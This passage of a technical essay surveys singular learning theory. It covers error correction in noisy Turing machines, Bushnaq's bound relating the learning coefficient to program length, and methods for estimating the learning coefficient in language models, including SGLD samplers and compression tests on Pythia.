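Suppose an instruction has two possible values and the machine misreads it with probability ε. If the program uses the instruction once and nothing corrects a misreading, the answer is wrong with probability ε. The squared error is ε², so λ = 1/2, as for the one-weight network with K = w².

Now let the program do the same calculation three times, with fresh samples each time, and take a majority vote. The answer is wrong only if at least two of the runs go wrong, which happens with probability

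3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

For small ε the squared error is about 9ε⁴, so λ = 1/4. Keeping the squared error below 10^(−8) requires ε below 0.0001 in the unprotected program, but only below about 0.0058 in the voting program. Both programs compute the same function, but the voting program is longer because it needs extra rows to repeat the calculation and count the votes. However, the instruction it protects contributes half as much to the learning coefficient. At a million examples, that reduction is equivalent to about five bits of program length.

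A program that corrects up to C misreadings fails with a probability of order ε^(C+1). Its squared error is of order ε^(2(C+1)), so the learning coefficient is λ = 1/(2(C+1)). Murfet and Troiani prove a bound of this form for many instructions at once. If only d particular misreadings are possible, and the program gives the right answer whenever at most C of them occur, the learning coefficient is at most d/(2(C+1)).

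A cruder argument gives a weaker bound for a single instruction. If a program withstands s misreadings, H has no terms below order s + 2, so λ ≤ 1/(s + 2), which is 1/3 for the voting program. The stronger bound uses the fact that H is a sum of squares. Each error probability inside the squares starts at order s + 1 or later, so H starts at order 2(s + 1) or later. This gives λ ≤ 1/(2(s + 1)), which is 1/4 for the voting program. The two bounds agree only for s = 0, where both are 1/2.

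The restriction to particular misreadings matters because if any instruction can go wrong, the one that sets the final state can too. No later step can repair that mistake, so no program on this universal machine would correct every single error. The instructions that carry out the vote can also go wrong. Suppose a program has 100 two-valued instructions that all matter, for a λ of 50. Voting would lower their contribution to λ to at most 25, and 20 unprotected instructions for the vote itself would add 10, for a total of at most 35. But this assumes that a mistake in one run stays in that run. On a Turing machine, a misread "next state" could send the program straight to its final state, skipping the vote, or make the head overwrite the result of another run.

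Murfet and Troiani call it an important open question whether error correction can lower λ overall once the correcting code is itself open to misreading. If one exempts that code, repeating the calculation often enough brings the cost of any number of instructions below any chosen level, and no fixed rate converts λ into program length. Without the exemption, nobody has settled the matter. (The repetition also takes time, which neither measure charges for.)

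### Error syndromes and the detectA machine

Murfet and Troiani worked out the geometry around one detectA machine by hand. The machine starts in the state "reject" with its head on the first symbol and runs for two steps. The inputs are A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, all equally likely.

| Symbol | State | Write | Next state | Move | Instructions where one misreading can spoil an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
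| blank | reject | blank | reject | stay | next state |
| blank | accept | blank | accept | stay | none |
| A | reject | A | accept | stay | next state |
| A | accept | A | accept | stay | next state |
| B | reject | B | reject | right | next state, move |
| B | accept | B | accept | stay | none |

The last column comes from counting error syndromes, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes. An error syndrome records, for every use of every instruction, whether the universal machine got the right value and, if not, which wrong value it got. The syndrome's weight is the number of mistakes.

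A "next state" instruction has eight possible uses in a two-step run. In the second step, the universal machine compares the current state with the state in each of the six rows, drawing a fresh copy of the current state each time. It uses a seventh copy if no row matches and the state has to carry over. The eighth use is to set the final state directly.

The "next state" instruction in the third row should be "accept". On the input BA, the machine first moves right past the B. In the second step it is in state "reject" over the A, and it uses this instruction to set the final state, so one misreading changes the answer to "reject", which is wrong. On the input AB, the machine uses the same instruction in the first step, and a single mistake does no harm. If the copy compared with the third row wrongly comes out as "reject", that row matches. The fourth row also matches, because it is compared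 with a correct copy, and both rows' instructions are to accept. If the copy for the fourth row is the wrong one, no row matches, and the state remains "accept".

For each kind of misreading k and input x, let Aₖ(x) be the number of syndromes with one mistake, of kind k, that spoil the answer. If wₖ is the probability of that misreading, then to first order

P(wrong | x, w) ≈ Σ Aₖ(x) wₖ

Only six of the 30 kinds ever appear in this sum. Call their probabilities a to f:

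- a: reading "reject" for the next state in the row for A and accept
- b: reading "accept" for the next state in the row for blank and reject
- c: reading "accept" for the next state in the row for B and reject
- d: reading "reject" for the next state in the row for A and reject
- e and f: reading "stay" or "left" for the move in the row for B and reject

The error probabilities are then about a for the inputs A, AB and AA, b + c for B, 2c for BB, and c + d + 2e + f for BA. Squaring and averaging gives

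H ≈ (1/6) [3a² + (b + c)² + 4c² + (c + d + 2e + f)²]

The right-hand side depends on only four independent combinations of the parameters, so H curves to second order in only four of the 30 directions. Of the 26 flat directions, 24 are misreadings that are harmless on their own. Many of these involve rows that the machine does not reach in two steps, so the flatness comes more from unused code than from clever design.

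In the other two flat directions, changes in the probabilities offset each other, such as when e rises by one unit and d falls by two. But d is already zero at the exact code and a probability cannot be negative, so these two directions point out of the space of noisy codes, as Murfet and Troiani note. Within the space, H is small only if all six probabilities are small, so they contribute 6 × 1/2 = 3 to the bound on λ, rather than the 4 × 1/2 = 2 suggested by counting curved directions.

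Pairs of the 24 remaining misreadings can still cause errors. On the input A, the machine could write B over the A in the first step, then misread the next state in the row for B in the second step and accept. If only these 24 misreadings are possible, Murfet and Troiani's bound for a program that corrects one error gives 24/4 = 6. Adding 3 for the other six misreadings gives λ ≤ 9 for the full space at this code, compared with 15 for a regular model. Program length doesn't reflect this difference, because the table has six rows in either case.

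### Structural Bayesianism

Murfet and Troiani generalize from such examples to a view they call structural Bayesianism. On this view, ordinary Bayesian model selection can favour one algorithm over another even if both compute the same function, because it also depends on how the algorithms respond to small changes. They write that the posterior concentrates on programs that "not only predict *well* but predict *properly*".

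Their clearest example of visible structure is a program that first sorts its inputs into two groups and then handles each group with separate rows. A misreading in one group's rows cannot affect the other group's answers, so no input is affected by both kinds of mistake, and the corresponding mixed second derivatives of H are zero. The formula for detectA is a small example. The probability a matters only for inputs that begin with A, the other five probabilities matter only for inputs that begin with B, and no term contains both a and any of the other five.

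However, different programs can have the same curvature in some directions. Murfet and Troiani also examined a second detectA machine, found in the sampling experiments, which overwrites the string as it runs. Its curvature for the misreading d is the same as the first machine's.

The posterior's preference between two exact codes comes entirely from their noisy neighbours, so it matters why we should consider noisy codes at all. Clift and colleagues argue from physics that a stored code is a stable state of some physical system, such as a magnetic memory, whose microscopic details keep fluctuating. Murfet and Troiani likewise say that nobody can rule out a tiny chance of a reading error.

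That justifies a little noise of a known size. It is a weaker justification for the model's learner, which starts with a uniform prior over all noise levels and infers the level of each instruction from the data. In a neural network the continuum needs no such justification, because the weights are already continuous. But a small change to a weight is different from a misread instruction, so applying the figure of 1/4 for a protected instruction to networks requires a further argument.

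### Dependence on the universal machine and the encoding

Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that the geometry is a property of a code on a particular universal machine, not of the program itself. They describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program, looks up the result in a built-in table and skips the calculation. Misreadings in the skipped part then have no effect, so the geometry no longer reflects that part's structure.

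Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits the difference between any two machines to a constant number of bits. Murfet and Troiani know of no counterpart for λ, and say it is unclear what such a theorem could state. It could not limit the difference to a constant. Suppose a universal machine reads every instruction three times and acts on the majority. Every instruction then has the protection of the voting program, including the one that sets the final state. A program with 1,000 two-valued instructions that all matter would have λ = 500 on the ordinary machine and 250 on this one, and the gap grows in proportion to the program's length.

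Even for a fixed universal machine, the choice of encoding can change the geometry. Murfet and Troiani derive their noise model from linear logic, a formal logic that tracks how many times an argument uses each premise. This determines which uses of an instruction count as separate samples. They claim only to have built one sensible map from programs to geometry. They expect the link between program length and the learning coefficient to hold for many other ways of adding noise, because unused code usually leaves flat directions. The finer links with a program's structure would generally be lost.

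Their universal machine is also not fully universal. It stores each symbol and state of the simulated machine on a single square, so it can run only machines up to a fixed size. Enlarging the table lets it run any finite collection of machines, but also gives every instruction more possible wrong values, which can raise λ.

Clift and colleagues suggest that synthesis often gets stuck at what they call siren minima, which are wrong but highly degenerate programs that can outweigh correct ones when data are scarce. They see a possible remedy in a better choice of programming language, because building useful subroutines into the universal machine changes the learning coefficients of both the wrong and the correct programs. This dependence on the machine also makes it hard to use λ as an objective measure of a program's simplicity.

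### What a fixed number of steps leaves out

The model uses only the state after exactly t steps, so a correct program that needs t + 1 steps does not count, however short it is. Solomonoff's sum has no such limit and is uncomputable, while H is a finite calculation. Because c(q) has the same time limit as λ, the theorem compares λ with a time-limited version of program length. This version agrees with the unlimited one only when t is large enough, and no general procedure can determine how large t must be.

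The choice of t also affects the geometry. Suppose the detectA machine reads an A in state "accept" and wrongly enters "reject". In a two-step run, this makes the answer wrong. With a third step, the machine reads the same A in state "reject" and returns to "accept". The earlier mistake then has no effect on the answer, and only a mistake in the third step makes it wrong.

The problem remains even if t is large enough for every correct program to finish, because λ depends on runs that contain mistakes, and a mistake can make a program that normally stops run forever. Murfet and Troiani therefore list the fixed t as a limitation. They suggest that it would be better justified if someone could show that programs which fail to settle into a stable final state lose posterior weight exponentially.

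## Bushnaq's error bound and Murfet's objection

A trained neural network has no transition table, so Clift and colleagues' theorem about noisy Turing machines does not apply to it directly. Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) instead adapts Solomonoff's error bound to neural networks. (SLT is singular learning theory, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, the study of program length.) The result covers Bayesian learning even when the data do not come from one fixed distribution. Bushnaq's example is a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then must label animals indoors.

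### Programs that label inputs

The learner sees an input, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the label. A probabilistic program μ produces each label from its input. The inputs can be anything, and they may depend on one another or change in character halfway through.

The hypotheses are all programs of exactly T bits, each with the same prior weight, 2^(−T). Each program reads the input and prints a probability that the label is 1. Programs that need fewer bits still get more combined weight, because their spare bits can take any values. For example, if T is 100 and μ needs only 20 bits, then 2^80 of the programs behave like μ, and their combined weight is 2^(−20). In general, the weight is at least 2^(−C(μ)), where C(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ.

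The learner's loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual label. As in the derivation of Solomonoff's bound, the learner's weighted average over all programs is at least the contribution of the copies of μ, so

total loss ≤ C(μ) + loss of μ

The learner therefore pays at most C(μ) bits for not knowing μ, however many examples it sees.

To make the learner computable, Bushnaq stops every program after t steps and gives it a fixed amount of memory. The true process may then be out of reach, but the same proof works for any program μ* that fits within the limits:

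total loss ≤ C(μ*) + loss of μ*

The learner does nearly as well as the best efficient predictor available. For example, suppose a 1,000-bit approximate program loses 0.01 bits more per example than the true process, while an exact program takes 5,000 bits. After 100,000 examples, the approximate program gives the tighter bound, with an excess of 2,000 bits against 5,000. After a million examples, its excess is 11,000 bits, so the exact program gives the tighter bound.

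Changing the universal machine adds the length of an interpreter, as in the invariance theorem. The new machine also needs a constant factor more memory, and its running time rises from t to about t log t.

### The bound for a network

For a network, Bushnaq replaces the programs with parameter settings w in a box of D dimensions, under a uniform prior. The network gives label y the probability f(y|x, w). Pick any setting w* that predicts well, and a tolerance ε. A setting w matches w* if, for every possible input and both labels, log₂ f(y|x, w) and log₂ f(y|x, w*) differ by at most ε. The term that replaces program length is

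C(w*, ε) = log₂ (volume of the whole box / volume of the matching settings)

This is the number of bits needed to pick out the matching region from the prior. The bound for N examples is

total loss ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + loss of w*

and it has a short proof.

1. By Bayes's rule, the learner's successive predictions multiply to the average, over the prior, of the probability that each setting gives to all N labels. The total loss is −log₂ of this average.
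2. Leave out every setting that does not match w*. This can only lower the average, since no term is negative.
3. For each remaining setting, every label's probability is at least 2^(−ε) times the one from w*. The product over N labels is therefore at least 2^(−Nε) times the product for w*.
4. The average is then at least the matching share of the box, times 2^(−Nε), times the product for w*. Taking −log₂ gives the three terms.

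The bound holds for every w*, every ε and every N, whereas Watanabe's formula applies to large samples. The parameters are real numbers, so setting ε to zero could make C infinite.

For example, suppose a network has one weight, w, and assigns label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), with inputs between −1 and 1 and a uniform prior for w between −8 and 8. Every weight within ε ln 2 of w* then matches it. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.001, C is at most 13.5 bits and Nε is 1 bit, so the learner loses at most 14.5 bits more than w*. With a million examples and ε = 0.000001, it loses at most 24.5 bits more.

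The learning coefficient of this model is 1/2, so Watanabe's theory predicts an increase of about 5 bits between a thousand and a million examples, while Bushnaq's bound rises by 10 bits. The KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from w*, but the largest difference in log probability grows in proportion to the distance, so the exponent here is 1 instead of 1/2. Bushnaq leaves open whether C generally behaves like λ′ log₂(1/ε) for some λ′ analogous to λ.

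### Why the worst case matters

The volume that defines λ contains every setting whose error is small on average over the training distribution. For example, a setting may agree with w* except on one kind of input, where it gives the correct label 1/32 of the probability and so loses 5 bits. If that input makes up one training example in 10,000, the average loss is 0.0005 bits. Over 1,000 independent samples from the training distribution, its expected total loss is half a bit. But if the next 1,000 inputs are all of the rare kind, it loses 5,000 bits.

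Independent sampling makes such a run of bad luck very unlikely. Bushnaq's definition guards against it by excluding the setting from the matching region unless ε is at least 5. Step 3 of the proof then holds for any inputs in any order. If some inputs will certainly never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, the definition can leave them out, which may lower C.

If w* gives the true probabilities, the definitions imply that C is at least as large as the corresponding term for the training distribution. Every matching setting then also has an average error of at most ε, so the matching region lies inside the one that defines λ. Bushnaq guesses instead that C would tend to be smaller.

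Suppose the one-weight network gets a second weight, so that its predictions depend on w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every outdoor picture. The training data don't constrain w₂, and λ is still 1/2. In indoor pictures x₂ varies, so a matching setting must have nearly the right value for both weights. At ε = 0.001, the upper limit on C rises from 13.5 to 28 bits.

The extra bits are the additional loss the learner may incur while finding w₂ after the move indoors. The bound covers the total loss of a learner that keeps receiving labels and updating. It allows a burst of errors just after the shift, and it doesn't apply to a network whose weights are frozen after training. Training outdoors leaves w₂ as uncertain as it was under the prior, so a frozen network drawn from that posterior could keep making the same mistakes indoors indefinitely.

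### Two conjectures about translation

The bounds for programs and for networks look alike, but C(w*, ε) may have little to do with program length. Bushnaq states two conjectures that would connect them.

The first is that the prediction error of a learner over time- and memory-limited programs exceeds that of any network setting w* by at most C(w*, ε), plus the number of bits needed to describe the architecture, plus a small allowance for rounding. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any chosen precision.

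Conversely, the second conjecture says that Bayesian learning on a network predicts as well as any limited program μ*, to within C(μ*) plus a fixed number of bits for setting up a universal machine inside the network. If both conjectures were true, switching from programs to networks would be almost like switching programming languages.

Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture fails for many architectures. The proof of the network bound requires only a family of functions with adjustable parameters, so it also covers polynomials. But a uniform prior over polynomial coefficients is unlikely to resemble one over programs. The conjecture therefore needs an architecture that can at least simulate a universal machine.

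Some transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can do that. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove that any Turing machine can be simulated on inputs of any length by a transformer with a fixed number of parameters of fixed precision. The transformer writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) and reads them back through its context window, the recent text it takes as input. The window works as a queue that holds the machine's tape. At each step, the transformer reads the oldest symbol in the window and the machine's current state, applies the machine's rule, and writes a new symbol at the end. The window needs to grow only with the machine's memory, not with its running time. For longer inputs, only the numbers that encode positions in the window need to change.

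Simulating a machine that runs for t steps on s squares of tape takes on the order of t × s steps of chain of thought. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the factor s to s^c, where a larger transformer can make c arbitrarily small. Both papers concern what a transformer can compute. The first paper uses "hardmax" attention, which uses only the best match, so its output jumps when the best match changes. Practical transformers use a smooth version called softmax, and the theory of λ needs a smooth (in fact analytic) dependence on the parameters. According to *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), Brösamle and Eckstein have since extended the simulation to softmax.

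These results each show that suitable weights exist, while the second conjecture is about how much of the parameter space behaves like a given program. Bushnaq originally expected that the ability to simulate a universal machine would be enough, but had difficulty with the proof for transformers. In the discussion of *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq describes an attempt that stores each bit of the program in one hidden unit. A short program leaves some units unused, and a very negative bias switches them off. Their other weights can then take almost any value that isn't large enough to overcome the bias, but the bias itself must stay very negative. The unused units are therefore more constrained than the unused bits at the end of a program. The resulting bound is C(μ*) times a factor greater than one.

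That factor multiplies the exponent, so if it is 2, the guaranteed weight of a 1,000-bit program falls from 2^(−1,000) to 2^(−2,000). Changing the universal machine, by contrast, multiplies all weights by at most a constant. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), it was still an open question as of September 2026 whether the bias in parameter space favours all short programs.

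### Murfet's objection

Murfet had objected to an earlier sketch of Bushnaq's argument, in which λ was "sort of" program length. The objection starts from a point Sterkenburg also made, that a bound like Solomonoff's holds for any prior over a countable list of hypotheses. Program length enters the bound only when someone sets the prior's weights to 2^(−K).

In a continuous family, the prior contributes a fixed amount that depends on its density near the truth, while the λ log n term grows with n. Murfet sees no clear reason to care mainly about the fixed term when the growing one also depends on what the learner is trying to predict. On this view, program length is central to Solomonoff's theory because the theory uses a countable list of hypotheses.

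For λ = 50, the growing term is about 997 bits at a million samples, which nearly equals the fixed term for a 1,000-bit program. This match depends on the sample size, since the growing term is 1,495 bits at a billion samples.

The objection is correct in the limit, but a logarithm grows slowly. If one region's λ is lower by 1 but the prior favors another region by 100 bits, the first overtakes the second only after about 10^30 samples. Larger differences in λ take effect sooner, but the fixed terms cannot simply be dropped.

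Bushnaq replied that the prior does not need an explicit term for program length. A transformer that feeds its output back into its input can run an interpreter, so a uniform prior over its weights is, in effect, also a prior over the programs stored in them. A shorter program leaves more weights free, so it occupies a larger volume of weight space, just as short programs are favoured on an ordinary machine because they leave more bits free.

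Bushnaq's construction at that point was very inefficient. With weights of b bits and d values passed between layers, it used b(4.5 + 2.5d) bits for each bit of program, or about 40,000 bits for 16-bit weights and d = 1,000. Bushnaq hoped to reduce the factor to one but had no proof.

This cost grows in proportion to the precision of the weights. For real-valued weights, Bushnaq expected (log n)/2 to replace b, because n samples determine a parameter only to within about n^(−1/2). The number of weights that a program fixes would then contribute to the coefficient of log n. Program length would therefore enter the term that grows with n, which would answer Murfet's point about where it belongs.

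Murfet answered that this would still be an upper bound on λ, obtained from unused code, as in the theorem for noisy Turing machines. Bushnaq agreed that it was only an upper bound and that the phrase "sort of" program length was misleading. A network can always compute a function by running a program for it, if the architecture allows, but it may have a more degenerate way of computing the same function. They had not settled how much lower λ could be. Murfet expected error correction to lower it below the number of bits used, and Bushnaq was trying to find out whether such schemes would work in a transformer.

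Murfet also pointed to a relation in which λ limits a description length. Each halving of the error takes about λ bits, so refining a known rough setting of the parameters through ten halvings takes about 10λ bits, or 500 for λ = 50. This leaves out the bits needed to describe the rough setting itself, and that number may be enormous. A low λ therefore means that the last digits of a solution take few bits to specify, but the solution as a whole may still have no short description.

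### Building program length into training

One can also choose an objective that penalizes program length, instead of hoping that the architecture favors short programs. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) use a two-part code, which adds the number of bits needed to describe the model to the number needed to describe the labels given the model. They construct codes for transformers whose minimum approaches the best possible total, up to a constant, as the limits on time and memory rise. Part of the transformer interprets a program stored in a series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. Under the prior, each bit of the program adds one bit to the model's description.

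This fits Murfet's description, since program length enters through a choice of prior. The guarantee applies to the minimum of the objective, but in Shaw and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training from random weights did not find the compact solution they had built by hand. They also had a storage problem similar to Bushnaq's. When the program is stored in the network's ordinary layers instead of the added vectors, the number of parameters and their bound on the description length both grow with the square of the program's length.

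*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) connects program length to weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small. The theorem applies to transformers that repeat the same layer and have fixed-precision weights. For a function of Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest possible weight norm, in suitable units, approaches K/log₂ K as K grows. A function with a complexity of a million bits would need about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size. The logarithm appears because most of the information is in which weights are non-zero, and specifying each position takes many bits.

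The theorem is about only the smallest network for each function, so it does not determine how much volume the function occupies. Musat's results on volume are partly negative. They describe what happens as the network grows when all the weights are drawn independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost no network ever produces output. If that number goes to infinity, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. Musat leaves open whether the infinite case could still give a sensible prior over programs.

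An older approach trains networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs, as Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did in *Learning Universal Predictors*. Such a network learns to predict a new sequence from its beginning without further changes to its weights, and ideally it would become Solomonoff's predictor. Its preference for short programs comes from how often they appear in training, and λ is not involved.

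A network that only approximates this ideal can lose the guarantee for particular sequences. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose total expected loss on the training distribution is within η bits of the ideal. Averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weight, the predictor's extra squared error is at most 0.69η. In a single environment of complexity K, the error can be of order η × 2^K, which is about a million for η = 0.001 and K = 30.

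Li and Teng's proof takes an opening sequence that is very rare in training and replaces the predictions after it with coin tosses. This hardly changes the average loss, but one environment always begins with that sequence, so the predictions there are coin tosses for a long time. They also prove an intermediate result for changes of distribution. If no environment is more than R times as likely in testing as in training, the average extra error is of order log R + Rη.

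### What AIXI would still need

AIXI's prior gives every computable environment a weight of at least 2^(−K), up to a constant. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, even if an adversary chooses the data, a rival can outperform a universal predictor of this kind only to the extent that the rival's code contains additional information about the data. A network of fixed size and running time covers far fewer environments. If the true environment is not among them, the mismatch can add to the loss at every step, and the total may have no finite limit. Bushnaq's second conjecture would supply the right weights for the programs the network can implement, but it would not let the network implement more of them.

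AIXI also plans many steps ahead. Bushnaq's bound limits the sum of one-step losses along the sequence that occurs, with the learner corrected after each step. Planning requires predicting long sequences before any correction arrives, and a small early error can change everything that follows.

AIXI also evaluates actions it does not take. An agent that always opens the left door never finds out what is behind the right one, so its mistakes about the right door add nothing to its measured loss. AIXI's estimates for such actions come largely from its prior. An agent with a network's prior could have the same low prediction error as AIXI and still choose differently, and the data it collects might never correct its estimates.

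## Measuring the learning coefficient in language models

The main practical advantage of λ over program length is that researchers can estimate λ in a trained network by moving the weights slightly and recording how much the loss rises. This advantage depends on how accurate the estimates are. Researchers can check them against exact results for small or linear networks, but nobody knows the true λ for language models.

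### From a volume to an average loss

The estimator that Lau and colleagues proposed follows from the definition of λ as a volume exponent. It samples parameters near the trained setting w* with probability proportional to e^(−τK), where K is the loss minus the loss at w* and τ determines how strongly the samples favour low loss. If the volume of parameters with K below a tolerance ε grows like ε^λ, the average of K over the samples is λ/τ, so multiplying the average by τ gives λ. The average is 1/(2τ) for K = w² and 1/(4τ) for K = w⁴, so λ is 1/2 and 1/4 respectively.

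The standard choice is τ = n/log n, where n is the number of examples. The total loss nL(w) then averages nL(w*) + λ log n, which matches the leading terms of the free energy. With a million examples, τ is about 72,000, so if L(w) averages 0.001 above L(w*), λ is about 72.

In a large network the draws come from a noisy version of gradient descent, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

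1. Start at w* and record the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples.
3. Change the parameters by (η/2)[−τ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)], plus random noise of variance η. The first term moves them downhill, the second pulls them back toward w*, and the noise stops them from settling at the bottom.
4. Repeat this many times, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest.
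5. Subtract the starting loss and multiply by n/log n.

### Settings and how they fail

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size η matters most. If it is too small, the parameters don't move far enough during the run, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors build up, and the estimate is too high or the run overflows. As a check, they calculate how often a standard test for numerical error would accept the steps, and aim for 90–95%. The run must also be long enough for the loss to level off. If the loss is still slowly rising at the end, the estimate may be much too low.

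The tie γ keeps the parameters near w*. If it is too weak, they may drift to a region with a lower loss than w*, which can even make the estimate negative. If it is too strong, it outweighs the loss, and the draws reflect the tie instead of the network. Suppose the loss in some direction is hw²/2, where h is the curvature. A perfect sampler then gives that direction a contribution of

½ × τh/(τh + γ)

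A direction with curvature well above γ/τ adds almost 1/2 to the estimated learning coefficient, while one with curvature well below γ/τ adds almost nothing. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10. With γ = 1 and a million examples, γ/τ is about 0.000014.

τ is an inverse temperature, so raising the temperature lowers τ. In theory, setting τ to any fixed multiple of n/log n gives the same λ once n is large enough. In practice, researchers often choose a temperature at which the sampler is stable, and the estimate depends on that choice. A lower temperature reduces the curvature a direction needs in order to count towards the estimate, so more directions count. The estimate settles at a definite value only if there is a clear gap between the curvatures of the constrained directions and those of the free ones.

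### Checks against exact values

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. A single matrix could compute the same function, but its λ would be different. For example, if the correct output is zero, a single 10 × 10 matrix has 100 weights and λ = 50, while two such matrices in a row have 200 weights and λ = 37.5. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived the exact formula for λ for any number of layers.

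In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) compared SGLD estimates with the exact values from this formula in randomly generated networks of up to 100 million weights. The largest had up to 40 hidden layers, and each run took 50,000 steps. The estimates were close at every scale. In a small nonlinear network, they compared SGLD with a slower method that uses the whole data set at every step. The two methods agreed almost exactly for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

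However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ of any exact solution, whereas the estimates were made at randomly chosen solutions, where λ can be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, calculated the exact local λ at each solution they tested and compared five samplers. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical solutions but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. In networks of about 10 million weights, the step sizes that made its estimates accurate on average also made a significant fraction of the runs diverge.

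RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size to each weight, was the most reliable variant. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, although its estimates at typical solutions were too high. Its failures are also easy to spot, because they produce estimates far above the theoretical maximum of d/2. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that plain SGLD can give a plausible but wrong estimate in a small language model, with no obvious sign of trouble.

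No theorem guarantees that these samplers work. The usual convergence proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the solution. In a three-layer linear network, the loss is a polynomial of degree six, so the gradient can grow as the fifth power of the distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling as an unexplained empirical fact.

### How far exact theory reaches

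Exact values of the learning coefficient are much harder to find for nonlinear networks. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) proves an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and explains the bound as a shopping rule.

In one example, a network with one input x, one output and 100 hidden tanh units computes Σaᵢ tanh(bᵢx), and the correct output is zero for every x. The Taylor series of tanh contains only odd powers, so the output is zero if Σaᵢbᵢ, Σaᵢbᵢ³, Σaᵢbᵢ⁵ and so on are all zero. When the weights are near zero, the sums with high powers are tiny anyway, so only the first few sums constrain the weights much.

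For a network with 100 hidden units, the upper bound on λ is half the number of consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, that add up to 100. The first ten odd numbers sum to exactly 100, so λ is at most 5. A regular model with the same 200 weights would have λ = 100.

For networks with one input, Kurumadani's bounds agree with the exact values Aoyagi found. With more inputs, they can be too high. For the two 10 × 10 matrices, the bound is 50, while the exact value is 37.5. Kurumadani leaves networks with more layers to future work, so this theory doesn't yet give a value to check a transformer estimate against.

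Researchers therefore check whether the estimates behave sensibly. Lau and colleagues found that training an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum lowered the estimated λ and raised accuracy on new images. They also trained a transformer with 3.3 million weights ten times and got very similar estimates each time, though these could all share the same error because they came from the same sampler.

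### A two-part code for singular models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check in data compression. They start from the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model with the shortest two-part code. The classical version assumes a regular model. Their version for singular models works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver share the architecture in advance. They also share a finite list of distributions, spaced so that everything the network can express is within a KL divergence of about 1/n of some entry.
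2. The sender finds the entry closest to the best fit and transmits its code word. The length of the code word is the negative logarithm of the share of parameter space that gives nearly the same distribution, so entries with a large volume have short code words.
3. The sender then encodes the n examples, using short code words for outcomes that this distribution makes likely.

A code based on the true distribution would need only the last part. The two-part message is longer by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded remainder, the same volume penalty as in the free energy formula. A finer list would need longer code words without improving the fit, because n examples determine the distribution only to within about 1/n.

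For the tanh network, the first term is about 100 bits at a million examples, compared with about 2,000 bits for a regular model with 200 weights. (The theorem assumes a finite set of possible outcomes, which the authors describe as a simplification.)

Quantisation, a practical form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a grid. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that a grid cell should have no more volume than the region of acceptable loss. With d weights and a tolerance ε, this requires about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, so a network with a higher λ should tolerate less rounding. But a cell that meets this condition may still not fit inside the region, since a long, thin region can have more volume than a cube without containing it.

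### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the prediction on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at points between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each saved model, or checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. This tolerance is generous because it lets the typical probability of the correct next token fall by about 40%.

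| Compression method | Relation to the estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Rounding within the range that minimises the loss | Higher λ needs more levels; linear over selected checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98 |
| Rounding within a range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but worse linear fits |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Higher λ mostly allows less compression, but the relation levels off late in training for the largest model |
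| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Higher λ mostly means less tolerance |
| Adding equal noise to all weights | Complicated, probably because the weights change in size during training |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison |

The fits with an R² of 0.98 leave out the checkpoints beyond the linear range. In most of the models, the estimated λ also rises steadily during training. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of levels gives a similar curve when plotted against the training step. A high correlation could therefore arise just because both quantities increase with training. A stronger test would compare models that have trained equally long but differ in λ.

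The experiments also test only the trend that the formula predicts. For a model with a billion weights and an estimated learning coefficient of 300, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight at this tolerance, while rounding each weight to one of two levels takes a whole bit per weight. The tolerance is also far too large for the formula, which describes vanishingly small errors.

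### What the estimates measure at scale

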